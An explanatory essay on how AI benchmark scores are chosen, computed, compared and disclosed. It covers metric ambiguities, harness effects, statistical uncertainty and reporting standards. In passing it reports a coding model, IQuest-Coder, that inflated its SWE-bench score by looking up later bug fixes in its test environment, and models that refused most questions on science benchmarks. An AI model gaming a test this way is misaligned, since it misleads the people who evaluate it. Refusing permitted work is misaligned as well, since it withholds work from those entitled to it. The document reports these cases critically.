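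Developers may also replace a test because they fear contamination. OpenAI was concerned that models had already seen the older software flaws in ExploitBench, so it built a second, internal version from flaws found between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, down from 100% on the old one. The drop doesn't measure contamination, because the new test may also be harder, but the lower score leaves room for later models to improve.

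Models also differ in purpose. MMMU, which combines images with college-level questions, ranked second among Western developers in the 2025 data and 30th among Chinese ones. Many of the open-weight models released that year handled only text and so couldn't be tested on MMMU, which probably explains part of the gap. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, ranked first among open-weight models and 14th among closed ones. Over the same year, announcements shifted from mathematics and coding tests towards tests of agents, which plan and use tools over many steps.

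A developer's results table can legitimately differ from last year's or a competitor's because the developer replaced a saturated test or chose tests that match its product. However, developers can apply these reasons selectively.

### Metrics kept by habit

Researchers often use a metric because earlier papers on the same task did. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) documented this habit using 32,209 benchmark results from 3,867 papers, taken from the public database Papers with Code. The database contained only one kind of metric for 77.2% of the 2,298 datasets. Accuracy was the most common metric, recorded for 38% of the datasets. It was the only metric recorded for 83.1% of those, although its weakness on unbalanced data was already well known. People entered these results by hand, so some papers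 probably reported more metrics than the database shows.

By those figures, a typical dataset in 2020 had a single metric, which everyone copied whether or not it suited the task. Launch tables in 2026 have the opposite problem, because each contains dozens of metrics and shares few of them with the next. But research on automated code review shows that copying continues.

Heumüller and Ortmeier screened 691 publications and found 24 studies, published between 2015 and 2024, that automated some part of code review. The tasks were predicting whether reviewers would accept a change, writing review comments, and revising the code. The studies used 48 different combinations of task and metric, 22 of which appeared in only one paper. Some of that variety is legitimate, because a comment and a yes-or-no prediction need different metrics. Marketing probably explains little of the rest, since these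 were research papers, not product launches. Authors seem to have added new metrics with no shared convention to follow, and sometimes without explanation. Two papers used a less common metric, the Matthews correlation coefficient, and neither gave a specific reason for choosing it.

The same field also still uses some older metrics, alongside the one-off ones, that fit it badly. BLEU, which researchers designed for machine translation, measures how many short sequences of words in a model's output also occur in a reference text. It can give a high score to a review comment that says the opposite of the reference if the two differ only by the word "not", and a low score to one that makes the right point in other words.

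BLEU works even less well for revised code, where most changes are small. A model that returns the code almost untouched will match the reference nearly everywhere. One group of researchers used a version adapted to code and got median scores above 80%, and they recommended counting exact matches instead. Another group proposed a metric called edit progress. If the original code needs *k*₁ edits to become the correct version, and the model's output needs *k*₂, then

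- edit progress = (*k*₁ − *k*₂) / *k*₁

On edit progress, a model that reduces the number of edits needed from four to three scores 25%, and one that changes nothing scores zero. The choice of metric altered the ranking. On one task, AutoTransform came first for edit progress but was not in the top three for exact matches.

Heumüller and Ortmeier nonetheless recommend that researchers keep reporting BLEU and exact matches for review comments until someone shows that a new metric is better. This is reasonable because a paper that drops the old metrics can't be compared with earlier work, but it also lets weak metrics stay in use for decades.

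Habit keeps benchmarks in use, as well as metrics. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the test's mentions in announcements that year came after this criticism.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, traced such complaints through 257 papers on language processing and machine learning from 1981 to 2024. One of their 22 groups of complaints, metric standardisation, covers metrics that researchers keep despite known weaknesses, definitions that differ between papers, and missing implementation details. It took up a larger share of the papers from 2022 to 2024 than of the earlier ones. This is weaker evidence than the code-review figures, because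 a count of critical papers measures how much attention a problem gets rather than how common it is, but it suggests that researchers had not solved the problem by 2024. Dhar and colleagues also checked two lists of questions that major conferences put to authors. The Association for Computational Linguistics asks which implementation and settings of a metric they used, while the machine-learning conference NeurIPS has no specific question about this.

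### One name for several calculations

Blagec and colleagues found, while cleaning up their data, 63 ways of writing the name of F1, including "F-Measure" and "H-Mean". This is a harmless nuisance, since a careful reader can match the names. Using one name for several different calculations is worse, because nothing warns the reader that the numbers aren't comparable.

The area under the curve (AUC) is a common example. It measures how well a model ranks items across flagging thresholds, but the name can refer to different curves. A ROC curve plots recall against the share of harmless items the model wrongly flags, while a precision–recall curve plots precision against recall. Random guessing gives an area of about 50% under a ROC curve, whatever the mix of classes, but under a precision–recall curve it gives roughly the share of positive items, which would be 2.2% for the code-review dataset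 above.

The two curves can make the same model look very different. The invented model in the confusion matrix flagged only 2.9% of the acceptable changes, which looks excellent on a ROC curve, but two-thirds of its alarms were false, which a precision–recall curve would show clearly. Among the studies that Heumüller and Ortmeier reviewed, one system for predicting rejected changes had a ROC AUC of 83%. A similar system had an AUC of 78%, but its authors didn't state which curve they used and published no code. A third system, which suggests review comments, had an AUC of 26%, taken from a precision–recall curve. Someone who assumed that all three were ROC figures would conclude that the third was worse than guessing.

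A metric's value can also depend on the software used to calculate it. In *Machine Learning Evaluation Metric Discrepancies across Programming Languages and Their Components*, Salmanpour, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) calculated about 60 metrics with 88 libraries, packages and functions in Python, R and Matlab. In one test, they predicted the survival of 408 cancer patients from medical scans and fed the same predictions to each library. Most libraries returned a precision of 0.09, but two returned 0.78, and another returned both values along with an average of 0.44. Each value was correct for some definition of precision, but the libraries differed in which outcome they treated as the positive class, the one the model is supposed to detect.

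The choice of positive class can turn a mediocre F1 score into an excellent one. In the code-review example, the same predictions give an F1 of 44.1% if rejected changes are the positive class and 98.2% if accepted changes are.

With three or more classes, even the averaging method can vary. Blagec and colleagues point out that researchers use two formulas for "macro F1". One averages the F1 scores of the classes, while the other averages precision and recall first and then combines them. Salmanpour and colleagues, for example, obtained precisions of 0.94, 0.60 and 0.90 for three classes of prostate cancer, and recalls of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.53. The first formula gives 0.77 and the second gives 0.79, a difference that would be a respectable lead in many papers.

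Salmanpour and colleagues call such cases reporting differences, because the libraries calculate different things under one name. They also found implementation differences, some of which look like errors. One Python library returned a *p*-value of 1.51 for a common statistical test, although a *p*-value is a probability and can't exceed 1. The researchers didn't check which libraries were right, and most of their data came from medical imaging. Launch tables for language models depend less on these libraries, because most of their rows give the share of tasks solved. For those rows, the harness causes more variation than the formula.

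The name of a language-model benchmark can also leave the metric unclear. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, has two metrics, and Anthropic reports both. One is the share of points a model earns on a rubric, a list of criteria for each task. The other is an Elo rating based on pairwise comparisons of models' answers.

| Model | Rubric score | Rank | Elo rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 1 | 1785 | 2 |
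| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.8% | 2 | 1611 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 3 | 1669 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 4 | 1800 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 5 | 1569 | 5 |

Opus 5.5 is fourth on one AA-Briefcase metric and first on the other, so a claim to lead on the benchmark means little unless it names the metric. Scores reported under the same benchmark name can also come from different tasks. In the same table, Claude Mythos 5.2 has 76.3% on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has 61%, but according to a footnote, each company's scores come from a different set of tasks.

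The filters on Claude Fable 5 created another pair of variants. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for the model, one including Opus 4.8's answers. Artificial Analysis published only a blended score, in which Opus 4.8 handled about 8% of the tasks. Each approach is defensible, but a table with one number under "Fable 5" doesn't show which approach the tester took.

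### Tests that developers win or wrote

A developer can also choose metrics because they favour its model. In Google DeepMind's table, a Google model has the best score on 15 of the 17 benchmarks. In Anthropic's, an Anthropic model leads on 13 of 14, though three of those rows contain no competitor's score. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but so would honest reporting, because a new model should beat older ones on most tests. Both companies also printed some losses. Google's table doesn't include Fable 5.2, which came out later and beats Carbon on four of the five benchmarks the two tables share.

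Tests of how well models handle long documents are a more suggestive case. Google DeepMind used GraphWalks, on which Gemini 4 Carbon scored 96.2% and GPT-6 Astra 71.8%. OpenAI left GraphWalks out of its launch table and used MRCR, its own test of finding particular items in very long text. Astra scored 100.0% and 96.3% on the two lengths shown, and the table has no scores for Claude or Gemini models. A reader of either table would conclude that its publisher's model handles long documents almost perfectly.

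Developers fairly often evaluate their models on tests they wrote themselves. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks, about one in six, that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models. OpenAI had created ten of the benchmarks it highlighted. Just over half of the 36 came out in 2025. Developers have good reasons to write tests, most obviously when none exists for a new ability, and other companies sometimes adopt them. But a developer that writes a test knows its format in advance and can decide what counts as success.

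Companies also choose which category to list a benchmark under. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding ability, but only 53.7% of the releases that included it in 2025 presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI first listed it under coding and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence", which sounds like marketing. Alibaba, however, listed it at various times under "text" and "post-training", which would be unlikely to appeal to customers and look more like carelessness than strategy.

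## When two scores on the same benchmark can be compared

Developers who report scores on the same benchmark may have run different tests. In one week around the start of September 2026, four companies published scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark of programming tasks: 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. Marie points out that these scores don't come from one controlled experiment. Meta and Google ran their own models and took their rivals' scores from the leaderboard of Datacurve, the company behind the benchmark.

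To conclude from two scores that one model is better than another, a reader needs to know that:

- both models attempted the same items
- the testers applied the same scoring rule
- both models ran in the same harness
- both had the same compute budget, which includes time, turns, attempts and reasoning effort
- each score belongs to the model version named beside it
- each score comes with a stated uncertainty

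If the test conditions match, any remaining difference comes from ability or chance, and the uncertainty shows how large a difference chance could produce. For a model that solves a share *p* of *n* items, with one run per item, the usual measure is

- standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. DeepSWE had 113 tasks at release, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, so a score of 74% has a standard error of about 4 points. The top three models are 1.7 points apart, or about two tasks. Even Fable 5.1's eight-point deficit is only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference, which doesn't account for any mismatch in harness.

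### Items and scoring rules

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, has 500 tasks, but some published scores cover fewer. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's critique of the benchmark, traces how the set-up changed between releases. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks and later models on all 500. OpenAI used 477 from o3-mini onwards. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set, depending on how it did on the other 23. Other conditions changed too, such as whether the model could reason before acting. According to the essay, only two of the SWE-bench scores in one table of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 are comparable with each other.

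Corrections to a benchmark also make its scores hard to compare. For example, Google's table lists Claude Opus 5's OSWorld 2.0 score as 75.4%, copied from Anthropic, while OpenAI's lists the official 70.2% and Meta's lists 68.3%.

Changing the scoring rule can matter even more. SWE-bench Verified counts a bug as fixed if the new code passes automated tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes. Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68% of these. METR reported its results as a percentage of that baseline, so an AI model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%.

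The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports how the scoring rule affects one model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes under the automated tests and about 8 minutes under the maintainers' verdicts. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. Both rules measure something useful, but scores produced under different rules can't be compared.

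A grader that makes mistakes can hide real differences between models even if everyone uses it. Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark, reviewed a set of attempts on SWE-Bench Pro and found that the automated graders gave the wrong verdict on about a third of them. If a grader reverses a fraction *e* of all verdicts at random, a true gap of *d* points shrinks to (1 − 2*e*)*d*. With *e* at one third, a 16-point gap would shrink to about five. Datacurve had an interest in finding fault, and real grading errors are unlikely to be random, but errors on this scale could help explain why leading models looked so close on older coding tests.

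### Harnesses

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

The largest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, an abstract-reasoning test. OpenAI's table gives 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran Astra with its own harness, which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance". *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Arc Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, also measured 99.9% for Astra with a powerful harness, but 63% with the standard one. Astra ranks first with either harness, but if Opus 5's score comes from the standard one, which the footnote does not specify, Astra's lead on the same harness is 33 points rather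 than 70.

A faulty test harness can inflate a model's score. IQuest-Coder, a small coding model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench because its test environment contained each project's full history, including the later bug fixes, which the model looked up. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes this case and another in which the score depended on the hosting company. The open-weight model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others. Epoch AI traced such differences mainly to cut-off answers and connection errors, which it had scored as wrong answers.

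Buyers can compare coding products in the harness each is sold with. But a researcher asking which model is better needs to run both models in the same harness, and preferably in several, because the first one tried may happen to suit one model better.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how much this matters. They defined reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked, so that 1 is perfect. For models tested on *t* tasks in *h* harnesses, it is

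- reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *H*/*h* + *E*/(*th*))

where *M* is the variance between models, *T* the variance that arises because models are good at different tasks, *H* the variance that arises because models suit different harnesses, and *E* everything left over. More tasks shrink the terms with *T* and *E* but leave *H*/*h* untouched.

They applied this to 29,923 attempts at tasks from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking fixed combinations of model and harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. Adding infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, and on the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are imprecise, since six of the nine benchmarks had results from only two harnesses. On Online-Mind2Web,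 the estimated agreement between two harnesses on the order of the models was 0.151, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Even so, leaderboards of this kind rank combinations of model and harness more reliably than they rank models.

### Compute budgets and model versions

OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, which tests how well models work out what compiled software does, show how extra attempts raise scores. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one and 68.7% within four. If Sol had an independent 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four. It evidently kept failing many of the same tasks, so no formula can convert a four-attempt score into a one-attempt score, and someone has to run the test again to get the one-attempt score.

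Averaging a benchmark score over more trials reduces its noise without changing its expected value, as when Anthropic averaged SWE-bench Verified over 25 trials for Opus 4.6 and five for Opus 4.7. Majority voting instead uses extra attempts to choose a single answer, the most common one, which usually raises the expected score. OpenAI's voting scores on the AIME mathematics problems used 64 answers per question for o1 but only eight for o3.

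For ExploitGym, a test of turning software flaws into attacks, OpenAI removed the standard six-hour time limit for its own two models, though it considers the effect small because they work quickly. The scores it lists under Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 belong to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Using Mythos makes sense for measuring what the underlying model can do, but a Fable customer could not expect the same result. OpenAI left the Fable models out of three science benchmarks because the models refused to answer most of the questions.

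### GPT-6 Astra's changing launch figures

A model's published scores can change within hours even when its name stays the same. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra and found that several figures had changed after the page was first published on 3 September 2026. The page now shows the original values again for all five figures below.

| Figure | First version | Later on 3 September | 4 September | Page now |
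|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent Chrome flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

OpenAI told Forlini that "most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points", depending on the model checkpoint, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. This is plausible. The FrontierMath percentages all fit a test of about 41 problems, in which case Fable 5.1's fall from 87.8% to 78% was a difference of four problems. Some revisions also favoured Anthropic. On a health benchmark, Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%.

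Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI changed the checkpoint, the harness or the budget, or only ran the test again. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two of the researchers behind *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, told Forlini that outsiders can't even calculate a standard error for the hallucination rate, because the system card omits the number of test items. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late revisions but wanted companies that revise a score to report what had changed in the test.

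### Accuracy on these items and on items like them

A stated uncertainty is useful only if readers know what it refers to. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the items of the same kind that could have been included.

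The same average can estimate both, but the uncertainty differs. For benchmark accuracy, chance enters only because a model may answer the same item differently from one run to the next. For generalized accuracy, the choice of items adds more. If a model has probability *p*ᵢ of solving item *i*, let *w* be the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) and *b* the variance of *p*ᵢ between items. With *n* items and *k* runs of each:

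- standard error for benchmark accuracy = √(*w* / (*nk*))
- standard error for generalized accuracy = √(*b*/*n* + *w*/(*nk*))

A hypothetical model is tested on 500 items. It always solves 300, never solves 100, and solves the other 100 half the time. Its accuracy is 70%, *w* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.16. The table gives the 95% intervals.

| | One run per item | Ten runs per item |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 70% ± 2.0 points | 70% ± 0.6 points |
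| Generalized accuracy | 70% ± 4.0 points | 70% ± 3.6 points |

Ten runs narrow the interval for benchmark accuracy to a third of its width but barely change the interval for generalized accuracy, because they repeat the same questions. The usual formula, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives ±4.0 points. With one run, that is right for generalized accuracy but twice as wide as it should be for benchmark accuracy.

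Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer checking whether an update has broken anything can compare benchmark accuracy, but a customer whose own questions aren't in the benchmark needs to compare generalized accuracy. A significant gap in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond's 198 fixed questions is not enough to conclude that one model is better at science.

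Generalized accuracy depends on the assumption that the items resemble a random draw from a larger population. Benchmark makers often choose items by hand or take them from a few sources, so the population can be hard to describe. The intervals also don't account for contamination, because memorised answers produce a high score with a narrow interval.

The NIST report also recommends a less familiar method, generalized linear mixed models, which jointly estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. This method makes more assumptions but gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy and shows where the variation comes from. For example, a group of AI models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Their results varied more from question to question on word problems about tables, and more between runs of the same question on judging logical arguments. To get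 a more precise score, a tester should probably add new table problems but run the existing logic questions more often.

### What item-level data can settle

Suppose model A scores 70% and model B 73% on the same 500 items, with one run each. Someone who has only the averages must treat the two results as independent samples:

- standard error of the difference = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 500 + 0.73 × 0.27 / 500) = 2.85 points
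- *z* = 3 / 2.85 = 1.05

By convention, a difference is significant if *z* exceeds 1.96. Two equally good models would differ by three points or more about 29% of the time, so B's lead could easily be due to chance.

However, the samples aren't independent, because both models answered the same questions. Items that both solved or both failed don't help to separate them. If B alone solved *x* items and A alone solved *y*, a paired test known as McNemar's test gives

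- *z* = (*x* − *y*) / √(*x* + *y*)

B's three-point lead means that *x* − *y* is 15, but the averages don't determine *x* + *y*, the number of items on which the models disagree. If that number is 51, about 10% of the benchmark, then B alone solved 33 items, A alone solved 18, and *z* is 15/√51, or 2.1.

| Items on which the models disagree | Only B solved | Only A solved | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
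| 15 | 15 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 51 | 33 | 18 | 2.1 |
| 203 | 109 | 94 | 1.05 |
| 285 | 150 | 135 | 0.9 |

Every row is consistent with scores of 70% and 73%. The calculation from averages in effect assumes the third row, where the models disagree on 41% of the items, as expected if their successes were independent. Real models tend to fail on the same items, so they usually disagree less and a paired test is usually more sensitive.

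With 51 disagreements the result is still not overwhelming, since a version of the test that corrects for small counts gives 1.96, right on the threshold. Readers need item-level data to find out which row applies, because a launch table doesn't show it. This is why some proposed disclosure standards would require developers to publish item-level results. The paired test doesn't correct for a mismatched harness. If B had better tools, a significant result shows only that B with those tools beat A.

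### Whether outsiders can reproduce developers' scores

Independent testers can check a developer's score by running the same benchmark themselves. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) would show beside each score whether anyone else had reported it. Epoch AI checked developers' GPQA Diamond scores for models released between 2023 and 2025, using the best model from each of eight developers for which it had its own results.

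| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
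| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. Mistral hadn't published a score, so its figure came from a third party that the company endorsed. Six of the seven scores that developers reported are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven are on average 1.1 points higher. If errors were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would happen one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence of bias.

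The check could not have detected modest inflation. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, a single gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points to count as significant, and the six models in OpenAI's September 2026 table span only 3.4 points on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI also seems to have used the wrong kind of interval. Developers and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions, so the relevant quantity is accuracy on those questions. If Epoch AI ran each question at least eight times, as it says it usually does, run-to-run noise in its GPT-5 score was at most 0.9 points, not 2.2. A test that combined this smaller error with the developers' own noise would have been more sensitive.

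*How We Built This*, the methodology page of the study *Close, But How Close?*, describes a newer check that supports the same conclusion. The researchers matched developers' scores with third-party scores for the same model and benchmark, using data up to March 2026. Developers' scores were typically about 0.2 points higher. Only 15 benchmarks had enough matched pairs, language models did much of the matching, and the researchers' own audit listed 27 problems with the method. An average gap near zero could also result from large gaps in opposite directions that cancel out.

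These results are fairly reassuring about simple question-and-answer tests. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss and got averages between 74% and 80%, a spread it attributed to noise. With coding agents, the harness alone can move a score by 11 or 15 points, so agreement on GPQA Diamond is weak evidence that outsiders could reproduce the DeepSWE figures.

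### How often readers get the details they need

Copied comparison scores are common outside launch tables too. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, drawn at random from those linked in a widely used software library. In 22, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports. Only eight developers reran the competing models under one set-up, and only eight reports included any third-party evaluation. Language models classified the reports and no human checked the results, though two of the models agreed well on these points.

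Academic papers often leave out the uncertainty in their scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) covers 227 papers that used a language model as a judge to compare systems. About 46% of eligible papers reported any uncertainty, and the study concludes that researchers are reporting differences too small for their benchmarks to detect. It could test that conclusion directly only for the 17 improvements measured on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark.

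Papers that introduce benchmarks don't always fully document their own runs either. Mahdi Naser Moghadasi began looking into this after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. The two reports had used different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi still couldn't settle which score to cite. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) then scored twelve well-known papers that introduced benchmarks, eight for agents and four for static tests such as MMLU. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for disclosing the benchmark's version and subset, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure, and averaged the marks. The harness mark didn't apply to static tests.

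| | Benchmark version | Harness | Settings | Cost | Failures | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight agent papers | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Four static papers | 1.00 | n/a | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

No agent paper reported the cost of its runs or identified its software environment precisely enough for someone else to recreate it. The SWE-bench paper, which predates most of today's coding harnesses, scored 0.20.

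One person scored the papers in a single pass, and twelve papers are too few to represent the field. Some of the marks also look inconsistent. The paper for MBPP, a static coding test, got full marks for cost because it reported its training compute, but the SWE-bench paper reported the same kind of figure and got zero. Giving MBPP zero for cost too would lower the static mean from 0.66 to 0.59. Moghadasi and Ghaderi partly blame the harness mark for the low agent mean, but by their own figures, dropping that mark would lower the mean slightly, to 0.36. The gap between the static and agent means comes mostly from cost and from vague descriptions of the benchmark's version and subset, which an author could fix in a few lines.

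## Standards for disclosing how a score was produced

Testers don't have to state a test's version, harness and settings in any fixed place, which is why Moghadasi had to spend an afternoon on two SWE-bench scores. Since 2025, researchers and government bodies have proposed several disclosure standards to change this. The proposals differ in how much information they cover, who compiles it and what happens when a field is left blank.

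### From model cards to records of single tests

Early standards described whole models. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document covering a model's basic details, test results and risks. The system cards that companies publish today follow the same idea. Also in 2019, the NeurIPS conference introduced a checklist for authors to describe their models, data, code and procedures. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) call the checklist perhaps the most successful reporting standard in machine learning, but note that developers' reports still often omit basic details about their methods.

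Newer proposals document evaluations instead of models. EvalCards and Eval Factsheets, which both appeared in late 2025, are forms for describing an evaluation. *Evaluation Cards*, from June 2026, is a separate project, although Ruchira Dhar, who led EvalCards, also worked on it. *Evaluation Cards* criticizes the earlier forms for showing the same page to engineers and regulators, who have different questions, and for making testers fill them in by hand, repeating work they have already done for a system card.

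STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, is narrower and more demanding. It applies to benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, the construction and grading of the test, how testers drew out the model's best performance, the results, the human baseline and the interpretation. Most criteria have a minimum version worth half a point and a stricter version worth a full point. For example, developers meet the minimum for test size by stating how many items they used. If they used only part of the test, full credit also requires the size of the whole test and how they chose the subset. A similar rule for coding benchmarks would have required OpenAI to explain why it used 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. Developers must also say whether a score on the test could be strong evidence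 that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For full credit, they must state which scores would count as strong evidence and whether they set those thresholds before running the test.

Every Eval Ever, launched in February 2026, is a file format with a public database. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes the format's four blocks of information: who produced the result and how, which model was tested and how it was accessed, the generation settings, and how to read the score. Testers can add the model's answer to each item, and they can leave fields blank, so the database keeps results that a stricter rule would exclude. Nobody can delete a record or quietly overwrite it, and when two records conflict, both stay visible.

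Small developers might object to the paperwork. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM should take little effort beyond that of running a rigorous test, that many criteria need only a few sentences, and that their three-page template may save time. This is easier to believe of a company with a safety team than of a start-up that has never recruited human experts for a baseline, though STREAM accepts an explanation of why a baseline wasn't feasible. Every Eval Ever requires much less. Its software automatically converts results from three common harnesses, so the extra work falls mostly on developers that built their own harness, and those tend to be large. Jan Batzner, who co-leads the project, told IBM Research that more metadata helps everyone, "especially small model providers". That seems plausible, because buyers have less reason to trust an unknown company's score.

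Some details are also dangerous to publish. STREAM lets a developer leave them out of its report if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and includes a statement from that body. However, a small developer may struggle to get an institute's attention.

### Government guidance

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on the first public draft of AI 800-2. The draft contains voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability a goal of evaluation alongside accuracy.

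NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version of the draft. In July 2026, an international group of government institutes completed guidance that still linked to the draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a new draft from November, covers a different kind of test.

*Best Practice* (2026), the July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on AI 800-2 and is addressed to third-party testers. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. One recommendation directly relevant to gaming is that testers who adjust prompts or scoring between runs should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A reader could then see how many settings a tester tried before settling on the published one. Under the guidance,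 testers should also score all models the same way, but may use different prompts for different models when the aim is to find the best each can do.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) makes the most far-reaching proposal, which is that testers should publish every question, answer and mark along with the average score.

| Proposal | Applies to | Asks for | If something is missing |
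|---|---|---|---|
| EvalCards, Eval Factsheets | A single evaluation | A description, filled in by hand | Voluntary |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks in a developer's report | 28 criteria, all met within that report | The report loses points |
| Every Eval Ever | Any benchmark result | Source, model, settings and score | The field stays blank |
| Evaluation Cards | The results in Every Eval Ever | 28 fields of its own, mostly filled by software | The card displays the gap |
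| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | Good practice from planning to reporting | Voluntary draft |
| Item-level proposal | Any benchmark result | Items, test conditions, answers and marks | Delays and private test sets allowed |

### How Evaluation Cards works

Evaluation Cards combines the run records in Every Eval Ever with benchmark descriptions that a language model compiles from papers and data repositories. The team chose the fields after reviewing 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewing 12 people who run evaluations or use them in policy work. The site has a detailed view for researchers and a plain-language summary for everyone else.

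Each score gets an address with up to five levels:

- family, a group of related benchmarks, such as all versions of MATH
- composite, a published index that combines several benchmarks, such as the one from Artificial Analysis
- benchmark, one set of items with a scoring method, such as MATH-500
- split, a part of the benchmark, such as algebra or the tasks in one programming language
- metric, such as accuracy or pass@1

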